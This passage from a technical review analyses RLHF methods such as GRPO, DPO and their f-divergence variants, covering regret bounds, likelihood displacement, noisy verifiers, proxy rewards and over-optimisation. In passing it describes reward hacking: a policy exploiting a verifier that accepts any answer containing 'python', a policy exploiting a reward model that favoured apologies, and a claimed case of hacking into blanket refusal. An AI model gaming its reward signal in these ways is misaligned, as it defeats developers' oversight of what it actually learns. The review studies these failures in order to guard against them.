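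When the policy produces B in a group of four, the other three responses raise the group's mean above 0.6 about 16% of the time. f-GRPO then treats B as a bad response, because it compares each response with its group's mean. The guarantee of improvement at every step assumes a comparison with the policy's true mean. The problem doesn't arise with right-or-wrong rewards, because a correct response always has a positive advantage in a group that also contains incorrect ones.

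Small groups can also reverse the average direction of a GRPO update. Suppose a policy gives one stock answer half the time, with a reward of 0.1. Another 35% of its responses score 0 and the remaining 15% score 1, all of them different strings. The mean reward is 0.2, so the stock answer's advantage is −0.29 in an infinite group, but in groups of four it averages +0.18. Most groups that include the stock answer contain no response that scores 1, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the 0.1 gap between the stock answer and the responses that score 0. Every other string is rare, so the average update mainly makes the stock answer more common, which lowers expected reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevents this reversal.

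### What finite-sample theorems promise

Theorems about finite data usually bound the regret of a learner that estimates the reward from data and then computes the exact update for that estimate. Regret here is the shortfall in the penalised objective.

A short derivation shows where the assumptions enter. Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the exact KL-penalised update for $\hat r$. Its regret is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, by the identity for $J_\beta$ from earlier sections. Moving gradually from the true reward to the estimate gives

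$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\,dt, \qquad \pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)+t\,e(y))/\beta}.$$

Regret therefore depends on the square of the error. In simple estimation problems with $n$ examples, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and so does the regret.

The difficulty is that the formula measures the error under the policies $\pi_t$, while the data come from some other distribution $\mu$. A coverage assumption connects them: no $\pi_t$ gives any response more than $C$ times its probability under $\mu$. Then

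$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2].$$

If the data come from the reference policy and all true and estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, $C$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This bound is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. It is so large at small $\beta$ because the estimate might overrate a response that rarely appears in the data, and a weak KL penalty lets the policy make that response much more likely.

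The bound for Pearson's divergence needs no such factor. A similar calculation shows that regret in the Pearson-penalised objective is at most $\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(e)/4\beta$, with the error measured under the reference policy alone. For a mean squared error of 0.01, the Pearson bound at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.025. The KL penalty at $\beta = 0.2$ is about as strong for small changes, but the KL bound is 3.7, which is useless when rewards cannot exceed 1.

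Low regret guarantees a higher reward than the reference policy's only if the regret is smaller than the difference between the optimal policy's objective value and the reference policy's. Under the KL penalty, this difference is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$, which equals 0.084 in the toy case at $\beta = 1$. These bounds still assume that the learner can choose any distribution.

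### Likelihood displacement

In a network, a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. This matters most for losses that compare responses. DPO trains on pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(y_w) - r_\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and $r_\pi$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio to the reference. Only the difference matters, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely.

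Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, one for how strongly a response refuses a request and one for how warm its tone is. The model multiplies each weight by the response's value for that feature and adds the results to the response's log probability, then rescales so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

| Response | Refusal | Warmth | Probability before | Probability after |
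|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm refusal (preferred) | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gushing compliance (not in the data) | 0 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Both labelled responses refuse, so refusal cancels in DPO's gradient, which raises only the weight on warmth. The last column shows the result of raising it by 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, yet the preferred response loses more than a third of its probability to an unlabelled response. Raising the weight further sends both the loss and the preferred response's probability to zero. This is called likelihood displacement, and it contradicts the claim that good responses gain probability.

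GRPO's negative examples can do the same. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group of two with one right and one wrong response moves the model in the same direction as a DPO pair does at the start of training. If only the warm refusal earns a reward, the step above cuts the success rate from 30% to 19%. The average update over all groups still points toward a higher success rate, because other groups contain the gushing compliance as a wrong answer. GRPO also draws new samples during training, so later groups will often contain that response and penalise it, a correction that DPO on a fixed dataset never gets.

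Pipano and colleagues measured displacement while training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three passes. The model's win rate against the version it started from dropped from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four.

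Researchers disagree about the main cause. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) lists explanations based on training dynamics, such as the similarity of the paired responses' internal representations, but traces the problem to the loss itself. It shows that DPO's loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, splits into a term that raises the log probability of favoured responses and a regulariser that compares every response with every other. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on labelled pairs, which leaves the overall level of those responses' probabilities undetermined.

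Their repair, PRO, groups all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response" and includes it in the regulariser. With the complete regulariser, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio of new to reference probability at the exact optimum, while preferred responses have a higher ratio and rejected ones a lower ratio. PRO's optimum has the same ratios for labelled responses and the same total probability for unlabelled ones. If each prompt has one preferred response, that response must gain probability, since the ratios average to 1 and its ratio is the largest. The guarantee requires that the policy can be any distribution and that an optimum exists, which depends on a setting of the method.

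### A condition on the divergence

Pipano and colleagues try to fix this by changing the penalty. DPO generalises to other divergences by replacing the implicit reward with $\beta f'(t)$, where $f$ defines the divergence and $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. They prove that the resulting loss also corresponds to a second optimisation problem, in which the penalty covers only the labelled responses. Suppose $f$ has its minimum at some $c$ below 1, and some unlabelled response scores at least as high as the labelled ones. Then every solution of the second problem gives each labelled response at most $c$ times its reference probability. For KL, $f(t) = t\ln t$ has its minimum at $1/e$, so preferred responses would lose at least 63% of their reference probability.

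They call $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above, and describe this condition as necessary but not known to be sufficient. They choose $f(t) = (\ln t)^2/2$, which gives a loss called SquaredPO. After four passes, the model trained with this loss had a 51.0% win rate against the starting model. Preferred summaries still lost probability, though less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those whose probability fell at first kept falling throughout.

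The condition depends on how one writes $f$, so it cannot be what separates the two losses. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ moves the minimum of $f$ but changes neither the full divergence nor the training loss. For example, $t\ln t - t + 1$ also produces DPO's loss exactly, and its minimum is at 1, so DPO is displacement-resistant by the definition.

A simpler explanation is that SquaredPO stops pushing the two log ratios apart much sooner. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, a common value for DPO. At that value, DPO needs a gap of 100 between the log ratios to bring the loss on one pair down to 0.31. SquaredPO reaches the same loss with a gap of about 3.4, by leaving the preferred response's probability unchanged and cutting the rejected response's to 3.4% of its reference value. DPO with a much larger $\beta$ would be a fairer comparison.

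### When the network cannot express the reward

Displacement can happen even when better solutions are available. DPO can also fail at its exact minimum with unlimited data, if no policy the network can represent has an implicit reward that matches the true one. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then selects the implicit reward that best fits the observed comparisons, which depends on which pairs people compared most often.

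Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a single parameter $\theta$. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the reference policy at $\theta = 0$ is uniform and has an expected reward of 1. Raising the first response's probability always lowers the probability of the second, which is the best response. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$, which correctly favors the first over the third. With $\beta = 1$ and only those comparisons, $\theta$ ends at 1, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and expected reward drops to 0.85. If all comparisons are between the first two responses instead, $\theta$ ends at −0.5 and expected reward rises to 1.20.

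Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$. Then $\theta$ rises, which is the wrong direction, only if $n_{13} > 2n_{12} + 1.65n_{23}$. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of the first and third responses must make up more than about 65% of the data. Pairs drawn evenly from the uniform reference policy fall below this threshold, so they would move $\theta$ in the right direction.

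In this example, improvement over the reference policy is not guaranteed even though coverage is good, with the reference giving every response a probability of one third. Maximising the KL-penalised objective with the true reward would not lower expected reward below the reference's, even with the same one-parameter policy, because the reference is one of the available policies.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response to account for the part of the reward that the network cannot express. A constraint keeps these numbers from changing the solution that reinforcement learning would reach, at least when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. After AuxDPO training on a general preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across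 subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. On another benchmark, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters became worse at telling good responses from bad ones after DPO, but improved after AuxDPO.

### Does a lower loss mean a better ranking?

DPO and reward models are both trained with a smooth loss as a surrogate for the share of pairs ranked wrongly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for a class of models they consider typical of neural networks, a loss close to the lowest achievable guarantees nothing about ranking errors.

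The proof uses one pair of nearly identical responses. Suppose no model in the class can give them scores more than 0.01 apart. With the logistic loss and $\beta = 1$, a model that ranks them wrongly by 0.01 has a loss only 0.01 higher than one that ranks them correctly by 0.01. If the data consist of this pair alone, the first model has nearly optimal loss but always ranks the pair wrongly. The same argument works with any smaller bound in place of 0.01, because some pair of responses satisfies it for every model in the class. A model's loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to optimal while the model ranks all the data wrongly.

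The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, because it concerns the excess over the best loss the class can achieve, not the loss itself. A misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a model with an average loss of 0.069 misranks at most 10% of pairs. The counterexample works because even the best model's loss on that pair is close to 0.69. In practice, such pairs may also be near-synonyms, where the ranking hardly matters.

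Whether real networks belong to the class is also debatable. Mohri and Zhong prove a positive result for finite datasets with consistent labels, if a network can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit. Such a network can make the gap between any two responses' scores arbitrarily large, which contradicts the assumption behind the negative theorem. The negative result therefore fits networks with bounded weights better than idealised networks without such bounds.

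The paper proposes adding a margin, so that the loss stays high until the preferred response leads by some amount $\gamma$. The resulting guarantee has an extra term for the model's inability to reach the margin, and in the counterexample this term makes the guarantee nearly useless. With $\gamma = 1$ and scores at most 0.01 apart, the bound still permits an error rate of 99%. A margin can help only where the network is able to separate the responses. The paper's practical method, SA-DPO, sets a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed DPO and won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text.

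## When the reward is noisy or stands in for another goal

Every guarantee so far concerns the reward the optimiser receives, which is usually a proxy for what developers want. Whether a guarantee also holds for that goal depends on which responses the proxy scores incorrectly.

### When a proxy cannot do harm

Let $v(y)$ be the true value of a response and $r(y)$ its proxy reward. The covariance identity holds for any property of a response, so an update with weight $w$ changes the average true value by

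$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(v, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

Suppose the weight depends only on the proxy and never falls as the proxy rises, as with an exact update under a KL penalty. The average true value cannot fall under any such weight exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v \mid r \geq t] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v]$$

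for every threshold $t$ that some responses reach. In other words, the responses that score at least $t$ must be, on average, at least as good as all responses.

The condition is necessary because an update can give weight 1 to responses that score at least $t$ and weight 0 to the rest. The new policy is then the reference policy restricted to the high-scoring responses. If their average true value is below the reference policy's average, the update lowers the expected true value. A strictly increasing weight that is close enough to this step function has the same effect.

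For the other direction, let the proxy take the values $r_1 < \dots < r_m$, with weights $w_1 \leq \dots \leq w_m$. Any such weight function is a sum of steps:

$$w(y) = w_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{m} (w_k - w_{k-1})\,\mathbb{1}[r(y) \geq r_k].$$

The constant $w_1$ has no covariance with anything, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(v,w) = \sum_{k=2}^{m} (w_k - w_{k-1})\,P_{\text{ref}}(r \geq r_k)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v \mid r \geq r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v]\big).$$

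Under the condition, no term is negative.

A positive correlation between the proxy and the goal does not ensure that the proxy passes at every threshold. Suppose that in the toy case only B is a good answer, and A and C are equally useless. The true values of A, B and C are then 0, 1 and 0, while the proxy rewards are still 0, 0.6 and 1. The correlation under the reference policy is 0.36. The proxy passes at a threshold of 0.6, because B and C together have an average true value of 0.6, above the overall mean of 0.3. It fails at a threshold of 1, because only C reaches it and C's true value is 0.

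| | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.380 | 0.300 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.548 | 0.344 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.698 | 0.335 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.920 | 0.166 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.989 | 0.027 |

A weak update helps because it changes the true value by roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(v,r)/\beta$, which is positive. A strong update moves most of the probability to C.

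If a proxy passes at every threshold, the average true value can't fall below the reference's, but it can still decline as $\beta$ decreases. If C had a true value of 0.5, for example, the average would rise from 0.40 to 0.58 at $\beta = 0.5$, then fall to 0.51 at $\beta = 0.1$. Ruling out such a decline requires the stronger condition that the average true value of the responses at each score never falls as the score rises. Weighting by score doesn't change those averages, so this condition still holds after every update.

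### Mistakes among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the proxy rearranges the same scores among responses. The KL divergence of the exact update then depends only on $\beta$, so different kinds of proxy error can easily be compared at the same KL divergence. A response with proxy score $u$ gets weight $e^{u/\beta}$, so errors at high proxy scores matter most.

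If the proxy reverses the order of the best share $c$ of responses, average quality tends to $1-c$ as the penalty weakens. By the threshold condition, quality cannot drop below the reference's 0.5 unless $c$ exceeds one half. If the proxy instead ranks the best 10% correctly but reverses all the others, their formula gives an average quality of 0.47 at $\beta = 1$, which is below the reference. At the weaker penalty $\beta = 0.05$, it gives 0.84, compared with 0.95 for a perfect proxy.

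Their experiments support the focus on top responses. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using a language model to grade answers against rubrics. With the initial rubrics, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B on medical questions. Refining the rubrics to distinguish between answers raised the win rate to 22.4% using one pair of good answers, 26.5% using one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% using several diverse pairs of excellent answers. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which may favour the method. However, scores on the separate HealthBench also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

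High-scoring responses are rare under the reference policy, so random samples provide little information about them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* therefore studies how to allocate a limited number of true labels along the path between the exact updates for the true reward and the proxy. A proxy can also become unreliable because the prompts or responses change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive on the training data but optimising it lowers the true acceptance rate.

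### Verifiers that make mistakes

A right-or-wrong verifier has only one threshold to check. Let $p$ be the reference policy's true success rate on a prompt, $\rho^+$ the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts (false positives), and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects (false negatives). Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{P(\text{accepted})}, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

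Accepted responses are therefore correct more often than average exactly when the two error rates add up to less than one. In that case, any exact update that favours accepted responses raises the true success rate, unless it was already 0 or 1.

The size of the improvement depends on whether the verifier's errors are random. If the verifier errs independently each time it scores a response, a correct response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The exact KL update on raw rewards then multiplies the odds of success by $e^{J/\beta}$. Random errors therefore act like a stronger KL penalty, and a small enough $\beta$ can still bring success close to 100%.

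If the verifier always makes the same mistake on the same response, no update based on its verdicts can distinguish accepted correct responses from accepted wrong ones, so the odds of success can grow by a factor of at most $(1-\rho^-)/\rho^+$. With $p = 0.1$, $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, this limits the success rate to 47%. At that limit, the verifier accepts every response the policy produces, so they all receive the same reward.

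*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same condition for gradual training with random errors. The share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero and grows until it dominates if $J$ is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds that the type of error also mattered in code-generation experiments testing this theory. With $J = 0.3$, final accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for a clean reward.

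Measured error rates usually give a positive $J$, but its size varies widely. The survey cites a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 benchmark with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, which gives a $J$ of 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same benchmark had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so its $J$ was 0.50. $J$ can be much smaller when a model checks its own work. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that self-verification caught only 9–13% of wrong answers to olympiad problems, so $J$ was at most 0.13.

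### Correcting for random errors

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, extend Mroueh's recursion for exact GRPO updates to random verifier errors. In terms of odds, it becomes

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)+\varepsilon}}\right), \qquad \mu = \rho^+ + J\,p_{n-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the share of the old policy's responses that the verifier accepts. If $J$ is positive, every policy in the sequence still beats the reference, for the same reason as with accurate rewards. They also prove that noise lowers the success rate at which the recursion settles. Their proof treats this fixed point as unique. When there are several, the result still holds if one compares the lowest fixed points with each other, or the highest.

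The loss can be large. With $\beta = 1$ and the same error rates as before, the success rate on a prompt that the reference policy solves 10% of the time settles at 33% instead of 45%. On a prompt that it solves 1% of the time, the success rate settles at about 7%, whereas accurate rewards would take it to nearly 100%. False positives keep the standard deviation of the rewards from becoming small, so rare successes no longer get such a large advantage.

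The correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J},$$

which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. For the mean-only variant, Dr. GRPO, this restores the size of the gradient that accurate rewards would give. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace that denominator with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

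They estimated the error rates of two learned reward models on a fifth of the GSM8K training set and trained two small language models on the rest. With the mean-only variant, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, going from 52.5% to 59.2%. On code generation with a different reward model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

These gains may come from a lower effective $\beta$ rather than from removing noise. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so in the mean-only variant the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, $1/J$. AdamW's updates depend little on the overall scale of the loss, so this is nearly the same as lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to about 0.005. A baseline with a tuned $\beta$ might do as well. The lower effective $\beta$ could also explain why the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%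 with artificial noise, well above the 65.7% it reached with accurate rewards.

Another comparison gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. In standard GRPO, correcting the reward without changing the denominator leaves every advantage the same, so the methods with and without this correction are mathematically identical. Yet accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8% when the correction was applied. The drop must come from something else in the training runs, although the paper presents it as evidence that the second part of the correction is necessary. It is larger than half of the mean-only gains on mathematics.

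The main experiments also omit ratio clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points in a short test. The correction still added 2 to 8 points in that test with ordinary clipping settings, so it does more than replace clipping.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any response that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger word that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because it gave the policy too little advantage.

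If $J$ is positive on a prompt, an exact update cannot cause this collapse, because it raises the probabilities of all accepted responses in proportion to their reference probabilities. Gradient training does not preserve those proportions. Writing a keyword is probably much easier to learn across prompts than solving each problem, so the network can shift almost all its probability to responses that contain the trigger.

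Ordinary weaknesses in a verifier don't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with test suites that naturally let some incorrect programs pass. False positives did not take up a growing share of the reward in any of the three model families tested, which is what the theory predicts when $J$ is positive. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks. A verifier can therefore fail on particular prompts even when the average $J$ looks safe.

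### What a KL penalty limits

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation as the reward model's score continuing to improve while actual quality eventually gets worse. If true value lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A very small KL divergence therefore rules out both large harm and large benefit. At a divergence of 1, the limit is 0.71, which offers little protection.

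When rewards are unbounded, the KL penalty may not even limit the expected proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy $r = v + \xi$ with error $\xi$. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an expected proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$.

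The proof raises the total probability of responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the expected reward, while the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P_{\text{ref}}(r > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence tends to zero. For example, suppose $P_{\text{ref}}(r>t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \geq 1$. Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the expected reward, with a KL divergence of 0.02. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, raising that chance to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 10.

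The other 999 responses in a thousand barely change, so the average true value hardly moves unless the true value is also heavy-tailed. A heavy upper tail in the reward also makes the normalising constant $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the exact update doesn't exist and the theorems about it don't apply.

If the error $\xi$ is independent of the true value $v$ and has light enough tails, an exact update improves $v$ by the same amount as it would if the reward were $v$ itself. This is because the weight splits into $e^{v/\beta}e^{\xi/\beta}$, and the second factor has the same average at every value of $v$. However, part of the KL divergence comes from raising the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if it has no upper bound.

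Errors that are independent of the true value also satisfy the threshold condition, however heavy their tails, because a better response is always at least as likely to score above any given threshold. A heavy-tailed independent error can prevent an order-preserving update from raising the average true value, but it cannot push that average below the reference policy's.

Errors that depend on quality are more dangerous. Suppose true value $v$ has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when $v$ is between −2 and −1, where its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, correlates positively with true value and has light tails. The exact update raises average true value from 0 to 0.72 at $\beta = 1$, but lowers it to −0.60 at $\beta = 0.5$, because the smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on the highest scores,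 which come mostly from bad responses with large positive errors.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in which errors occur when $v$ is between −1 and 1. They state that average true value tends to 0 as one selects ever higher scores. The limit is actually 1, but this doesn't undermine their point, since true value still stops growing even though the proxy is unbiased.

Dependence between error and quality is probably the more relevant problem at present. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found score distributions consistent with light tails. An automated search found a token sequence with an unusually high score, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise expected reward by only about 0.02. They attribute the over-optimisation seen in earlier experiments to dependence between error and quality.

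GRPO limits the influence of extreme scores because no standardised advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for groups of four. This bound does not help if the proxy ranks the responses wrongly. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a related problem in choosing among sampled responses, where rare responses with extreme proxy scores can dominate the selection even when scores lie between 0 and 1.

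Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Raising the ratio to a power makes large increases in rare responses expensive. At order 2 this is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is Pearson's divergence, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

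$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq \sigma_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.87, so a Pearson divergence of 0.02 allows a gain of at most 0.12. The policy that gained 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a Pearson divergence of about a million.

In experiments with artificial heavy tails and with token sequences chosen to fool the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of the proxy and kept it closer to a trusted reward. The bound limits how much the proxy can rise but doesn't guarantee progress on the goal.

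### The f-HAL safety experiment

A reward model can give high scores to a surface feature that usually accompanies good behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to reward apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. Haldar and colleagues tested whether adding preference data, as in their hybrid loss f-HAL, limits such exploitation.

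The experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The preference data marked whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it. For GRPO and f-GRPO, the reward came from a DeBERTa model trained on different data, which recorded human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The total score is the mean of a robustness score and a utility score. The robustness score averages four measures: how well the model's internal representations separate safe from harmful prompts, how well it resists each of two sets of attacks, and how accurately it classifies toxic text. The utility score averages three tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning. The ranges in the table cover six divergences.

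| Training method | Total score, 7B | Total score, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO | 37.0–54.6 | 26.8–35.0 |
| Hybrid f-HAL | 53.3–66.3 | 41.2–55.4 |
| Preference data alone, same divergences | 51.2–66.1 | 40.7–57.1 |

Adding preference data to f-GRPO helped a great deal at both model sizes, while adding the learned reward to preference data made much less difference. On the 7B model, the hybrid scored higher than preference data alone for four of the six divergences and 1.6 points higher on average. On the 1.5B model, it scored higher for only two, by about half a point or less, and 1.2 points lower on average.

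Haldar and colleagues attribute GRPO's low scores to reward hacking that led the model to refuse everything. Their evidence is the 1.5B model's two answers described earlier, about fake credit card numbers and recycling. But 98% of attacks from one set and 97% from the other succeeded against the same model, which is hard to reconcile with blanket refusal. The model also scored 2.5% on instruction following, while every other method scored at least 25%, so training may have damaged it more generally.

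The comparison doesn't isolate over-optimisation either. The preference data covered when to comply and when to refuse, which is close to what the robustness tests measure, while the reward model was trained on other data. GRPO might have scored poorly because its reward was less relevant to the tests, even if it didn't exploit any errors. Comparing the reward model's scores with independent judgements of quality throughout training would help separate the two explanations.

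Haldar and colleagues did not test the reward-density assumption that their theorem on f-HAL depends on. A first test could score the preferred and rejected responses with the reward model. That model was trained on different preferences, so it may not rank an appropriate refusal above a harmful answer.

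## What the measured gains show about the theorems

Mathematics experiments test the theorems more cleanly than safety experiments do, because a program can check the answers without a learned reward model. In Haldar and colleagues' mathematics experiments, f-GRPO usually scored higher than GRPO, mostly by about a point or less. The theorems don't predict this difference.

### The f-GRPO mathematics results

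Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, LIMR and OpenRS, three problem sets they describe as increasingly difficult. For each model and training set, they compared GRPO with f-GRPO under six divergences, using right-or-wrong rewards.

They then tested every model on GSM8K's test questions, the 500 problems of MATH500, and the competition problems in AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. Each model answered every problem 16 times, and its score is the share of correct answers. These are the scores of the 1.5B model after training on LIMR.

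| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 71.7 | 60.6 | 43.3 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| f-GRPO, Hellinger | 72.7 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| f-GRPO, Jensen–Shannon | 72.5 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| f-GRPO, KL | 72.3 | 61.6 | 41.7 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| f-GRPO, Pearson | 72.6 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| f-GRPO, reverse KL | 72.7 | 61.7 | 43.8 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
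| f-GRPO, total variation | 72.4 | 61.5 | 43.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 |

On GSM8K, training with either method adds about 50 points, and choosing f-GRPO over GRPO adds at most one more.

Haldar and colleagues rank the methods on each test and average the ranks. Six divergences, two models and three training sets give 36 comparisons between f-GRPO and GRPO. f-GRPO has the better average rank in 30, ties in one and does worse in five.

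Ranks don't show the size of a difference, so the next table gives f-GRPO's lead over GRPO in percentage points, averaged over the six divergences.

| Model and training set | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, LIMR | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| 7B, LIMR | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | +1.4 | +0.8 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
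| 1.5B, OpenRS | 0.0 | +0.4 | +2.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 7B, OpenRS | +1.1 | +1.1 | +2.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The best evidence for f-GRPO comes from MATH500, where it leads in 32 of the 36 comparisons and on average for every model and training set. It probably has a real advantage of a little under one point on that test. On AMC23 and AIME24, the two methods are about equal.

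The theorems concern reward on the training prompts, and the closest measured match is the GSM8K test after training on GSM8K. On that test, all six versions of f-GRPO do better than GRPO with the 7B model but worse with the 1.5B model.

### Small tests and shared baselines

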